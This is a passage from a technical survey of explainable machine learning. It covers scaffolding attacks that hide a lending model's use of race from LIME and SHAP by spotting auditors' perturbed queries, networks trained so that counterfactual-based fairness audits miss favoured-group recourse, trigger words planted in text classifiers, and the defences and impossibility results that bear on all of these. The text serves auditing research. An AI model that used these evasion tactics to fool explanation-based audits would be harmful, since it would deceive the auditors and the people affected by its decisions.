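Carmichael and Scheirer use these scores in two programs. CAD-Detect compares the scores of real records with those of the explainer's perturbed inputs, and a large difference suggests a scaffold. CAD-Defend removes perturbed inputs with very low scores and draws new ones before calculating the explanation. The table shows the difference CAD-Detect measured.

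| Data set | LIME, no scaffold | LIME, scaffold | SHAP, no scaffold | SHAP, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 separates the scaffolded models from the others. For LIME, the threshold must lie between 0.11 and 0.12, and an auditor with one unfamiliar model would have no reliable way to choose such a precise value. CAD-Defend succeeded more clearly with LIME. On COMPAS it made race prominent again, and the explanations matched the features the model used about as well as they did without an attack.

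A high difference does not prove that a model was built to fool LIME or SHAP, because CAD-Detect would not reliably distinguish a scaffold from an ordinary model that extrapolates badly, like the regression that predicted a house price of −$1 million.

An attacker who knows about the defence could run the scaffold only some of the time, which Carmichael and Scheirer did not test. The harmless branch could use a decoy correlated with race, such as a postcode, so that its decisions usually match those made about nearby real people. The attacker could also watch for thousands of similar queries from one account, which is why Carmichael and Scheirer advise auditors to send queries slowly.

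### More realistic queries

The scaffold depends on recognising perturbed inputs, so an auditor can also make them harder to recognise. Carmichael and Scheirer mention a version of SHAP that takes its background data from people similar to the applicant, and a version of LIME that is constrained by expert-written rules about which values can occur together. Both weaken the attack, and so does EMaP, which takes small steps away from real data.

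Conditional replacement counters this attack best, because its exact SHAP values depend only on real inputs, on which the scaffolded classifier and the original biased one give the same outputs. For the lender with ten matching fields, it gives the payment record 0 and each matching field 0.05. This shows that the payment record is a decoy, but not which of the ten fields the lender uses. In practice, errors in estimating which values occur together could still produce artificial inputs that the scaffold detects.

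### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

In *SHLIME* (2025), Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues multiplied each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP value. They were trying to combine LIME's resistance to inaccurate detectors with SHAP's more gradual decline against accurate ones. On COMPAS, SHLIME reliably identified race until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then deteriorated gradually.

The auditor needs only the two explanations for this. But the test assumed an attacker who had prepared for either LIME or SHAP, but not both, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build a detector against SHLIME. Mia and Pritom's combined detector shows that preparing for both methods is practical, although they did not test it on SHLIME.

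Multiplication is also a poor choice against such an attacker, because a feature disappears from the result if either method gives it zero. In the ten-field lender example, the payment record's value is about 500 times the job's under LIME, 7 times under SHAP and 3,500 times under SHLIME, so the combination makes the false explanation look more convincing. The product also loses information about direction, since two negative values give a positive one.

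### A guarantee against a different attacker

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against an attacker who changes a limited number of words in a text to make a classifier give the wrong answer, while keeping those words out of the explanation. The guarantee does not cover someone who builds a dishonest model.

Their method works only for a classifier that makes a prediction for each of many random subsets of the words and takes the majority vote. A word's importance depends on how often the subsets that contain it are assigned the winning class. Changing a word can affect only the predictions for those subsets, so an attacker who changes enough predictions to alter the result tends to raise the importance of the changed words. Wang and Jia use this to derive a minimum number of changed words that must appear near the top of the explanation. The guarantee weakens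 as the attacker changes more words.

In one test, they planted trigger words in film reviews to cause wrong classifications. On average, the five words their method ranked most important included 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison favours their method because they calculated the Shapley values for the underlying classifier instead of the full voting system. Using the full system would have needed far more queries.

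The auditor needs no reference data but has to trust the company that runs the classifier. The guarantee does not cover a lender that designs its own model to discriminate. The voting system could help against scaffolding because its explanation reuses the votes that decided the case, so it sends no separate queries for a detector to recognise. Wang and Jia do not test this use, and an outside auditor would still have to verify that the votes the lender reports produced the decision.

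## Counterfactuals that are implausible, unstable or manipulated

LIME and SHAP query the classifier on unrealistic inputs to compute an explanation, but a counterfactual search can return such an input as the explanation. For example, a refused applicant, (0,1,0), has a clean record but no job or payslips. The nearest input that the lender approves is (1,1,0), which adds a job without payslips. No real applicant has that combination, but the advice to get a job is still useful, because the payslips will come with it.

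The second lender, which scores payslips instead of jobs, would give worse advice. Its nearest counterfactual for the same person is (0,1,1), which adds payslips without a job. The person could follow this advice only by forging payslips to deceive the lender.

### The same search as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. An attacker finds one by looking for the smallest change that flips the decision, which is also what a counterfactual search does.

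Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two searches give the same answer. Suppose the score is f(x) = w · x + b and the decision changes at 0. The shortest straight-line move to the boundary is

δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 3 and 4 and a score of −5, the move is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A well-known attack called DeepFool takes exactly this step, and repeats it with a new gradient if the model is not linear. Wachter's search approaches the same step as λ grows, provided that it uses squared straight-line distance.

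They also compared the methods on census and COMPAS data, using logistic regressions and neural networks. For each person, they ranked the features by how the counterfactual search changed them and by how the attack changed them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.90 to 1.00 when both methods followed gradients or both used a generator of realistic data, and mostly 0.63 to 0.86 when one method followed gradients and the other used a generator. The set-up partly explains the agreement, because every method could change every feature and used straight-line distance rather than the distance Wachter and colleagues recommend.

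### What separates the two

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but saw two differences. Attacks usually make tiny changes to many features, while a good explanation changes only a few. Attacks on images also tend to produce pictures that could not occur naturally and so don't describe a possible world.

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that neither the number of features changed nor the plausibility of the result distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Other researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, which is the smallest number possible but explains nothing. Adversarial images can also work after being printed and photographed, so they are possible inputs. Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally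 the same and differ only in what their features mean. A person can understand "if your income had been £45,000", but not a list of new pixel brightness values.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues that the main difference between the two is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. The argument uses an imaginary classifier that is always right. This classifier has no adversarial examples because nobody can fool it, but it still has counterfactuals, such as a handwritten 9 that closely resembles a given 3.

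Another, smaller difference, according to Freiesleben, is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. Closeness matters for an explanation because people can mistake an unnecessary change for a cause. If a counterfactual needlessly changes an applicant's gender, the applicant may conclude that gender mattered when it did not.

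The perfect classifier shows that "counterfactual" and "adversarial example" have different meanings, but it doesn't refute Browne and Swift's main point that one procedure produces both. Freiesleben's stronger reply is that Browne and Swift's explanation doesn't fit current practice well. Researchers have built attacks on loan models whose features are meaningful, and others have produced apparently sensible counterfactuals for images.

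In 2026 work on training models, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues use another definition of "adversarial". They count an altered input as adversarial if no feature has changed by more than a small limit, whether or not the model misclassifies it.

These positions classify the forged payslips differently. Browne and Swift would call (0,1,1) an explanation, because anyone can understand it. Altmeyer's team would not call it adversarial, because one feature has changed completely. Freiesleben would call it adversarial if the lender ought to refuse such a person, but not if nobody can say what the right decision would be. Freiesleben's test is the most useful for a lender, which loses money on wrong approvals. But an investigator can't apply it with queries alone, because the model's answer doesn't show whether it is correct.

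Freiesleben also explains why the same search often finds errors in images and sensible advice in tables. Photographs of different classes lie far apart, so the nearest input with a different label probably lies in the gaps between training examples, where models are unreliable. Tables have fewer features with simpler dependencies, and a search that changes few features often leaves those dependencies intact. The lender example is an exception, because changing only one feature breaks the link between the job and the payslips.

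### Staying near real data

One remedy is to accept only counterfactuals that resemble real inputs. FACE, which Poyiadzi and colleagues published in 2020, links each real record to similar ones and gives a link more weight if it is long or crosses a region with little data. It then looks for the path with the lowest total weight from the person's record to one that has many similar records around it and that the model gives a high enough probability of approval.

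Suppose the nearest approved customer is 3 units away with nobody in between, and another is 6 units away along a chain of similar customers. If a connection can span at most 1 unit, FACE returns the second. It can return only real kinds of applicant, so for the refused applicant (0,1,0) it returns (1,1,1), with both a job and payslips. FACE needs a sample of real data and the model's predictions, but no gradients, so it suits an outside investigator. However, it can't suggest a combination of features that nobody in the sample has.

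Van Looveren and Klaise guide the search with prototypes, which are typical or nearby examples of the desired class. In a version that Slack and colleagues later tested, the search minimises the usual penalty for missing the target score plus

β × (sum of absolute changes) + (sum of squared changes) + (squared distance to the nearest example of the desired class).

The last term pulls the answer towards real data but doesn't guarantee a realistic one. For the original applicant (1,1,1), with β set to 1, the input (0,1,1) has a total of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while the realistic input (0,1,0) has a total of 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. Both score 0.3, so the search still picks the one with the lower total, which has payslips without a job. It would pick the realistic input only if the weight on the prototype term were more than doubled.

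A third approach searches the latent space of a generator trained on real data and turns each candidate back into an ordinary input. This makes the counterfactuals more realistic, but one type of adversarial attack uses the same search. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same objective if they share a generator and no features are held fixed, so a realistic counterfactual can still be an adversarial example.

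### Training the model itself

These methods don't change the model, so another search can still find unrealistic counterfactuals that require only small changes to the input. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) try to remove these counterfactuals by changing how the model learns. During training, they repeatedly search for counterfactuals for the current model and use the results in two ways.

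One training term lowers the model's score for finished counterfactuals and raises it for real examples of the target class. The model gradually stops approving unrealistic inputs, so later searches have to go closer to real approved cases. Unfinished counterfactuals, in which no feature has changed by more than a small limit, serve as adversarial examples that the model must still assign to their original class. The model's owner can also mark features such as age as unchangeable, which tends to make the model rely on them less.

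The table compares this with ordinary training for a small neural network on four data sets. The first results column shows the change in the average distance between the counterfactuals and real examples of the target class. The other two columns show results from searches that could not change age.

| Data | Distance from real examples | Size of the change needed | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
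| Census income | no clear effect | no clear effect | from 99% to 70% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100% in both |
| Credit-card default | −10% | +18% | from 100% to 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | from 100% to 97% |

On the California housing data, counterfactuals became more realistic and easier to reach. On the credit-card data, people had to change more, and a quarter of the searches found no counterfactual. Altmeyer and colleagues expect some of this, because realistic counterfactuals tend to be further away and the training is designed to remove those that require only small changes. They add that longer searches would succeed more often. But the distances cover only successful searches, so the credit-card figures leave out the people whose counterfactuals were hardest to find.

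The trained models also resisted adversarial attacks much better, which supports the view that implausible counterfactuals and adversarial examples have a common source. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was mostly unaffected, but it fell substantially on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Only the model's owner can use the method, and they could misuse it by steering explanations towards features that some groups find harder to change.

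### When the model changes

A small update to the model can make a counterfactual fail. The refused applicant (0,0,0) needs a job to reach a score of exactly 0.5. If retraining lowers the weight of the job from 0.4 to 0.39, the applicant scores only 0.49 with a job, and the lender refuses them again.

Two equally accurate models can disagree even without new data, as the two lenders' models do about (1,1,0). They agree on (1,1,1), so requiring a realistic counterfactual would have avoided this failure, but it would not have helped the applicant who lands exactly on the threshold.

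*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) addresses both implausibility and instability. Its method, CROCE, trains 40 versions of the model on random resamples of the data. The consensus for each training example is the average of the 40 probabilities of the desired class. CROCE then trains a normalizing flow, a type of generative model, to learn which inputs are common at each level of consensus. Finally, it searches for the smallest change that produces an input typical of real data with a consensus of at least γ.

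The user can raise γ for more safety without retraining the models. γ is not the share of models that agree, although Kostrzewa and colleagues sometimes describe it that way. A consensus of 0.7 can mean that all 40 models give a 70% probability of approval, or that 28 give 100% and 12 give 0%.

They tested the counterfactuals on models that CROCE had not used. In the harder of two tests, they trained 30 models on resamples of data that had not been used to train the original model. The table shows how many of these models accepted the average counterfactual for HELOC, a data set of 10,459 credit records. PPCEF looks for realistic counterfactuals but does not account for model change, while RobX and BetaRCE are earlier robust methods.

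| Method | Neural network: size of change | Accepted | Logistic regression: size of change | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 1.79 | 65% | 1.80 | 42% |
| BetaRCE | 1.86 | 79% | 2.70 | 90% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.7 | 2.20 | 93% | 3.38 | 99.9% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.8 | 2.56 | 97% | 4.41 | 100% |
| RobX, most robust setting | 3.35 | 97% | 4.68 | 99.6% |

The original model accepted at least 99.6% of the counterfactuals from every method in the table, so checking them against that model would have revealed almost none of these failures. PPCEF's results also show that realism alone does not prevent them, even for a simple model. CROCE gets the best results for a given distance on the neural network, but the applicant has to make a larger change. At γ = 0.8, the change CROCE requires is 43% larger than PPCEF's for the neural network and about two and a half times as large for the logistic regression.

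All 40 new models were trained on the same kind of data as the original model. If a recession changed who repays loans, or the lender switched to a different type of model, the 40 versions might not represent the change, and in that case their consensus would be a poor guide. An outsider would also need the training data to build them.

### A guarantee for small updates

*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) uses a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Its method, PSCE, looks for a counterfactual whose predicted probability of the desired class is high on average (at least 1 − δ) and has low variance across the plausible weights. It also favours inputs that are realistic according to a generator.

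They prove that after an update, the average probability is at least

(1 − δ) − 2√(KL / 2),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the update moved the distribution over the weights. With δ = 0.05, the counterfactual is certain to stay above 50% if KL is at most about 0.101. The bound is more cautious than it needs to be. A probability always lies between 0 and 1, so a standard argument removes the factor of 2 and allows a divergence four times as large.

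Duell and Fan checked the bound on breast-cancer data by adding 1% of the training data at a time. The guaranteed minimum probabilities ranged from 0.969 to 0.983, and the actual probabilities stayed above 0.997. But they updated only the last layer of the network, with a very low learning rate, and the divergence never exceeded 0.0005. In their experiments, larger updates made the bound much less informative. A lender also learns the divergence only after an update, so it can't give an applicant this guarantee in advance unless it limits how much the model can change.

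In a broader comparison on five data sets, they measured validity, the share of counterfactuals that reached the desired class. The ranges below cover the five data sets, for two ways of representing uncertainty about the weights.

| Method | Bayesian network | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| PSCE | 87% to 100% | 92% to 100% |
| Schut's method | 85% to 100% | 90% to 100% |
| BayesCF | 68% to 100% | 48% to 100% |

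PSCE did not always reach the desired class most often. On e-mail spam data with dropout, it did so 91.8% of the time, compared with 99.0% for Schut's method. But its counterfactuals were more realistic than both competitors' on all five data sets, measured by distance from real data. The comparison leaves out distance from the original input, so we can't tell how much more people would have to change to follow PSCE's counterfactuals than the other methods'.

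Neither method protects an applicant as well as the contractual promise that Wachter and colleagues suggested, which would hold however much the model changed. But the robust methods can make such a promise cheaper for the lender, because the updated model would rarely reject an applicant who had made the changes the promise required.

### A model that hides its nearest counterfactuals

A dishonest company can also exploit the search itself. Some auditors check fairness by finding a counterfactual for each refused person, using its distance from the person's original input to measure how hard it is to get a better decision, and comparing the average distances for two groups. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks that pass this check but let the company offer one group a much easier way to succeed. Unlike the scaffolding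 attack on LIME and SHAP, this attack needs no detector or second model.

The attack works on searches that follow the slope of the objective downhill, as Wachter's does. Suppose only one feature can change and the search starts at 0. The objective has a ridge at 0.2, a nearby minimum at 1 and a distant one at −10, and the model approves the person at either minimum. From 0, the search moves away from the ridge and ends at −10. If the company first changes the person's value to 0.3, the search starts on the other side of the ridge and ends at 1. This shift of 0.3 reduces the required change, measured from 0, from 10 to 1.

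Slack and colleagues train the network to have such ridges where they want them. They first learn the network and one small shift to the inputs of everyone in the favoured group, so that the network is accurate and the shifted inputs are close to approval. They then fix the shift and continue training the network, so that the search finds equally large changes for both groups when it starts from the real inputs, but smaller changes for the favoured group when it starts from the shifted ones. For this second stage, they need to know how the counterfactual moves when the network's weights change, which they calculate from the search's objective and the counterfactual it returns.

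The table shows the results for Communities and Crime, where the desired outcome is a prediction of low crime. The protected group is communities with a Black majority. All costs are distances from the unshifted input.

| Search method | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| Wachter, with a penalty for changing many features | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 |
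| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |

An auditor who used Wachter's search would find counterfactuals at almost equal distances for both groups, while the company could offer the favoured group counterfactuals 20 times closer. The manipulation was weaker against the other methods, and with DiCE a gap between the groups remained visible. On German Credit, where the search used seven features instead of 99, the shift only roughly halved the favoured group's distances. In one example from that dataset, changing a man's age by half a year produced a much closer counterfactual.

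On Communities and Crime, the manipulated networks were nearly as accurate (77.9% to 81.1%) as an ordinary network (81.2%). Checking the counterfactuals for realism would not have exposed the manipulation either, because the counterfactuals found after the shift were more realistic than the ordinary network's.

With Wachter's search, the ordinary network's average costs were 22.70 for the protected group and 19.11 for the favoured one. This suggests that the manipulated network looks fair because the search does badly for both groups, not because the protected group's position has improved. Slack and colleagues don't report what the shift would do for the protected group, so their figures show that the company can choose who hears about the near counterfactuals, but not whether the two groups' true nearest counterfactuals differ.

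### Making the manipulation harder

Slack and colleagues tried three defences. The first changes where the search for a counterfactual starts. They tested each starting rule on a new network manipulated with that rule in mind, so the attacker always knew the defence.

| Start of Wachter's search | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group after the shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
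| the input itself | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 80.9% |
| the average approved input | 42.4 | 42.3 | 2.50 | 81.4% |
| a random point | 16.2 | 15.7 | 3.79 | 80.2% |
| the input plus random noise | 11.7 | 10.3 | 8.59 | 75.3% |

Noise works best, because a ridge can't reliably separate two starting points that both move at random. The shift then cuts the cost by a factor of only 1.2. Slack and colleagues describe the lower accuracy as a drawback of this defence, but it is the accuracy of a network trained to defeat the defence. An honest company can add noise to its searches without retraining its model, so the loss of accuracy mainly affects manipulators.

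The second defence is to let the search change fewer features. When Slack and colleagues removed features ten at a time, from 99 down to 59, the manipulation became less effective and accuracy hardly changed. But the search can no longer suggest changes to the removed features, and changing one of them might be the easiest option for a particular person.

The third is to use a smaller model, which has less freedom to form ridges. With a quarter of the parameters, the benefit of the shift fell substantially, but accuracy dropped from about 80% to 72%. An auditor also can't normally choose the size of a company's model.

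Slack and colleagues also call for searches that are guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual, which would remove this attack completely. The near counterfactuals, at an average distance of 1.76, exist whether or not anyone applies the shift. A guaranteed search would return these or closer ones from any starting point, so the average distance for the favoured group could not be 35.31. If the protected group's nearest counterfactuals were further away, the auditor would see the gap.

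The solver must also guarantee that the counterfactual is as close as possible to the original input. If it only ensures that every change is necessary, it could still return the distant counterfactual, because undoing any part of a large change might lose the approval. A white-box solver such as MACE minimises distance, but it may be too slow for a network with four layers of 200 units and 99 numerical inputs.

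An auditor who can only query the model can get part of the benefit by searching from many noisy starting points, with several methods, and keeping the closest counterfactual for each person. The distance to any counterfactual is an upper bound on the true minimum. If a few extra searches sharply reduce one group's average distance, the first search overstated how much people in that group would have to change to get a different result.

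## What attribution scores fail to predict

A feature attribution can mislead people even if the model's owner is honest and the calculation is exact. A SHAP value compares an applicant's score with an average. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for flexible models, this value may carry no information about how the score would respond to a change in a feature. A refused applicant who learns that income contributed +0.3 to their score may therefore be wrong to expect the score to rise if they earn a little more.

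### One value for three different models

Suppose a model has a single feature, x. Half of the background data has x = 0 and half has x = 2. The model outputs 0.3 at both values and 0.6 for a person at x = 1. SHAP contributions must add up to the person's output minus the average output, so the only feature gets the whole difference, 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

The calculation uses the output at 0, 1 and 2 and nowhere else, so the model can do anything in between.

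| Model near the person | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Output at 0 and 2 | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| flat | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| falling | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| rising | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| rising | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

If approval requires a score of 0.65, this person is refused. Raising x to 1.1 would get them approved in the first row, and lowering it to 0.9 would in the third, but neither change would help in the second. All three rows have the same SHAP value. The last two models give this person and their near neighbours the same scores as the first model does, yet their SHAP values are 0 and −0.3.

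Unrealistic inputs do not cause this, because 0, 1 and 2 are all values the feature actually takes. Conditional replacement also gives 0.3 in the first three rows, since there is no other feature to condition on.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues consider attribution methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for local accuracy, which fixed the SHAP value at 0.3 in the example. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input. LIME doesn't have both, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

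The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the person's value, and some of the background data lies outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models includes models that behave in any specified way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy the second assumption, because the common ReLU type can reproduce any function made of straight pieces.

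Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test, in which the user sees the attribution and decides between two model behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability of answering "rising" when the model is rising, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "falling" when it is falling. Each is the worst case over all models with that behaviour. A user who ignores the attribution can get a sum of 1 by flipping a coin (0.5 and 0.5) or by always answering "rising" (1 and 0). They prove that with a complete and linear method, no rule for reading the attribution can make the sum exceed 1.

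The proof generalises the table. For any behaviour near the person and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. We can build it by keeping the behaviour fixed inside the range and tilting the straight lines outside it until the average output gives the required value. If there are other features, we can choose a model that does not depend on them, and linearity reduces the problem to one feature. We can therefore build one model that rises near the person and another that falls there, with identical attributions. Any rule based on the attributions classifies both as falling with the same probability p, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

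The result also applies to two practical tasks, recourse and detecting spurious features. For recourse, the user asks whether slightly higher values of a feature give a higher average output than slightly lower ones. For spurious features, which a model should ignore, the user asks whether the output stays constant as the feature changes or moves by at least some amount ε, for example whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. In both cases, the user can't be sure of doing better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's overall result. The fourth row of the table shows why values close to zero don't imply this.

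### Yes/no features

The proof doesn't apply to yes/no features, which have no nearby values. But *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models in which a feature that determines the prediction gets a SHAP value of exactly 0. Such a model needs only two yes/no features. Suppose these four combinations are equally common.

| First feature | Second feature | Score |
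|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The average score is 0.45. For the person (1,1), the first feature raises the score by 0.05 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.05 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 0. The second feature's SHAP value is 0.05. SHAP therefore ranks the second feature higher, but changing that feature would leave this person's score at 0.5, while changing the first would raise it to 0.6. LIME with a very narrow kernel gives the first feature −0.1 and the second 0, which reverses the ranking.

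### Do trained models behave better?

Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages, in response to the objection that the models in the proof were chosen to make SHAP fail and that trained models may behave better. They take the formula f(x) = axⁿ − x, draw a from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at x = 1. They conclude that if the background average of xⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models.

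However, the proof drops a term and so holds only if the background average of x itself is 0. With n = 2 and a background split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a lies between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. If the background is split evenly between 0.8 and 1 instead, the attribution is 0.18a − 0.1 and the signs differ only about 2% of the time. SHAP is a much better guide to small changes when the background consists of people similar to the one being explained.

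The experiments give more direct evidence about trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images, and explained 20 inputs per network. To find the true answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

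These results partly reflect how the researchers interpreted the scores. In the recourse test, they took a higher attribution as evidence for increasing the feature. This can fail even for a linear model, where a below-average income gets a negative contribution although more income would help. A user could correct for that by dividing the contribution by the difference between the person's income and the average. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that interprets scores the same way, and the scores also performed poorly in the test for spurious features, which ignored their sign. The image results are weaker evidence about visible objects, because each feature was a single pixel.

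The objection holds for models that are known to be simple. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the models that give the observed prediction and keep those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex, measured by how well its members can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. An investigator who can only query the model usually doesn't know whether it is that simple, so the owner would have to disclose this. The title of a 2023 blog post, *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it*, is much the same complaint.

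### An answer to a different question

Another defence is that SHAP was never meant to predict the effect of a change. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attribution methods differ, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because each follows from its own assumptions. On this view, 0.3 is the right answer for all three models in the first example, because each gives the person 0.3 more than the average. By the same reasoning, the SHAP values in the average-case result are not wrong, even in the 31% of cases where they point the wrong way.

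This is a good defence of the calculation, but it gives up the uses that Bilodeau and colleagues criticise. Someone who wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether a model ignores a watermark, needs a different method. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task exactly, then choosing a method that solves it.

### Asking the model directly

Many tasks can be done by changing the feature and looking at the output. In the one-feature example, querying each model at 0.9 and 1.1 distinguishes the rising, flat and falling models.

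Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries it takes to check whether a model responds to a feature anywhere in a range of width δ. The user tries n random values and reports a dependence if the output ever changes. This never raises a false alarm. It can miss a real effect, but not easily if the output can't change by more than L per unit. If the output moves by ε at some point, it must also move at least a little at every value within ε/L of that point. The probability of hitting one of these values is

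1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries find the effect 92% of the time.

An effect that may depend on ten features together is much harder to find. Each query succeeds with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% success rate takes roughly 20,000 queries. They also prove that no other way of choosing queries does much better in the worst case. For comparison, their SHAP calculations on tabular data combined 500 coalitions with 100 background rows, which can take 50,000 queries for one input.

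Both figures are too optimistic if the effect is largest at the far edge of the range, where only half the nearby values lie inside it. Reaching 90% then takes 11 queries for one feature and more than 22 million for ten. The user also has to know L, which can't be read from a black box. Decision trees have no such limit, so random queries can miss a narrow step.

### Disagreement between methods

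Many users run several methods and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had seen the results conflict. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods couldn't be compared, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

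Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on the same predictions. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. On news articles, most pairs put about one of the top 11 words, or none, in the same position. On photographs, where LIME and Kernel SHAP used the same few image patches as features, the two agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

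Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide between the explanations.

Some of the disagreement is sampling noise. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran Kernel SHAP and LIME repeatedly on the same 120 predictions of a random forest trained on census data. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run, though the two methods used different numbers of queries. Patel also rounded everyone's age to the middle of a wide or narrow band and left the forest unchanged. The resulting change in the value for age exceeded the method's own run-to-run noise in all six tests for SHAP, but in only two for LIME.

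Rounding ages changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people and barely changed the ranking of the features. Yet between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in SHAP's value for age without any change of class. A large change in an attribution is therefore a poor sign that the decision has changed. The new value can still be correct, because rounding alters both the person's age and the background ages that SHAP compares it with.

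*XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool that treats disagreement between LIME and two versions of SHAP as a warning to look more closely before acting. That is sensible, but agreement is less reassuring than it seems. In the one-feature example, every complete method returns 0.3 for the same background, and none shows whether the output is rising or falling. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This could help if it makes the model simpler around each input, but it could also just remove the warning.

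Even a single method can give conflicting answers if the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP can identify different features as important in equally accurate models of different types. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful to the model and stable. The two lenders show why, since they make the same decision on every real applicant, yet a faithful ranking puts the job above payslips for one and below them for the other.

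### Checking methods against planted rules

Researchers can find out which method is right by planting a rule in the model. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) did this with recent language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The audit covered LIME, Kernel SHAP and leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time, and included 86 cases with a planted rule.

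Rules that either of two words can trigger are a useful test. Suppose the probability is 0.99 if at least one of the words is present and 0.01 if neither is. When a text contains both, removing one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each word a score of zero. SHAP gives each 0.49, which is a better guide to what the model relies on. A direct test would have to remove both words at once, which the user might not think to do.

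The scale of the output also affects the result. For rules of this kind, Kernel SHAP identified 57% to 82% of the interactions between the two words when it used probabilities, depending on the model. With log-odds, which keep changing noticeably as a probability approaches 0 or 1, it identified 89% to 100% without extra queries. For rules that needed both words, the two scales worked about equally well.

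### Looking for an unknown shortcut

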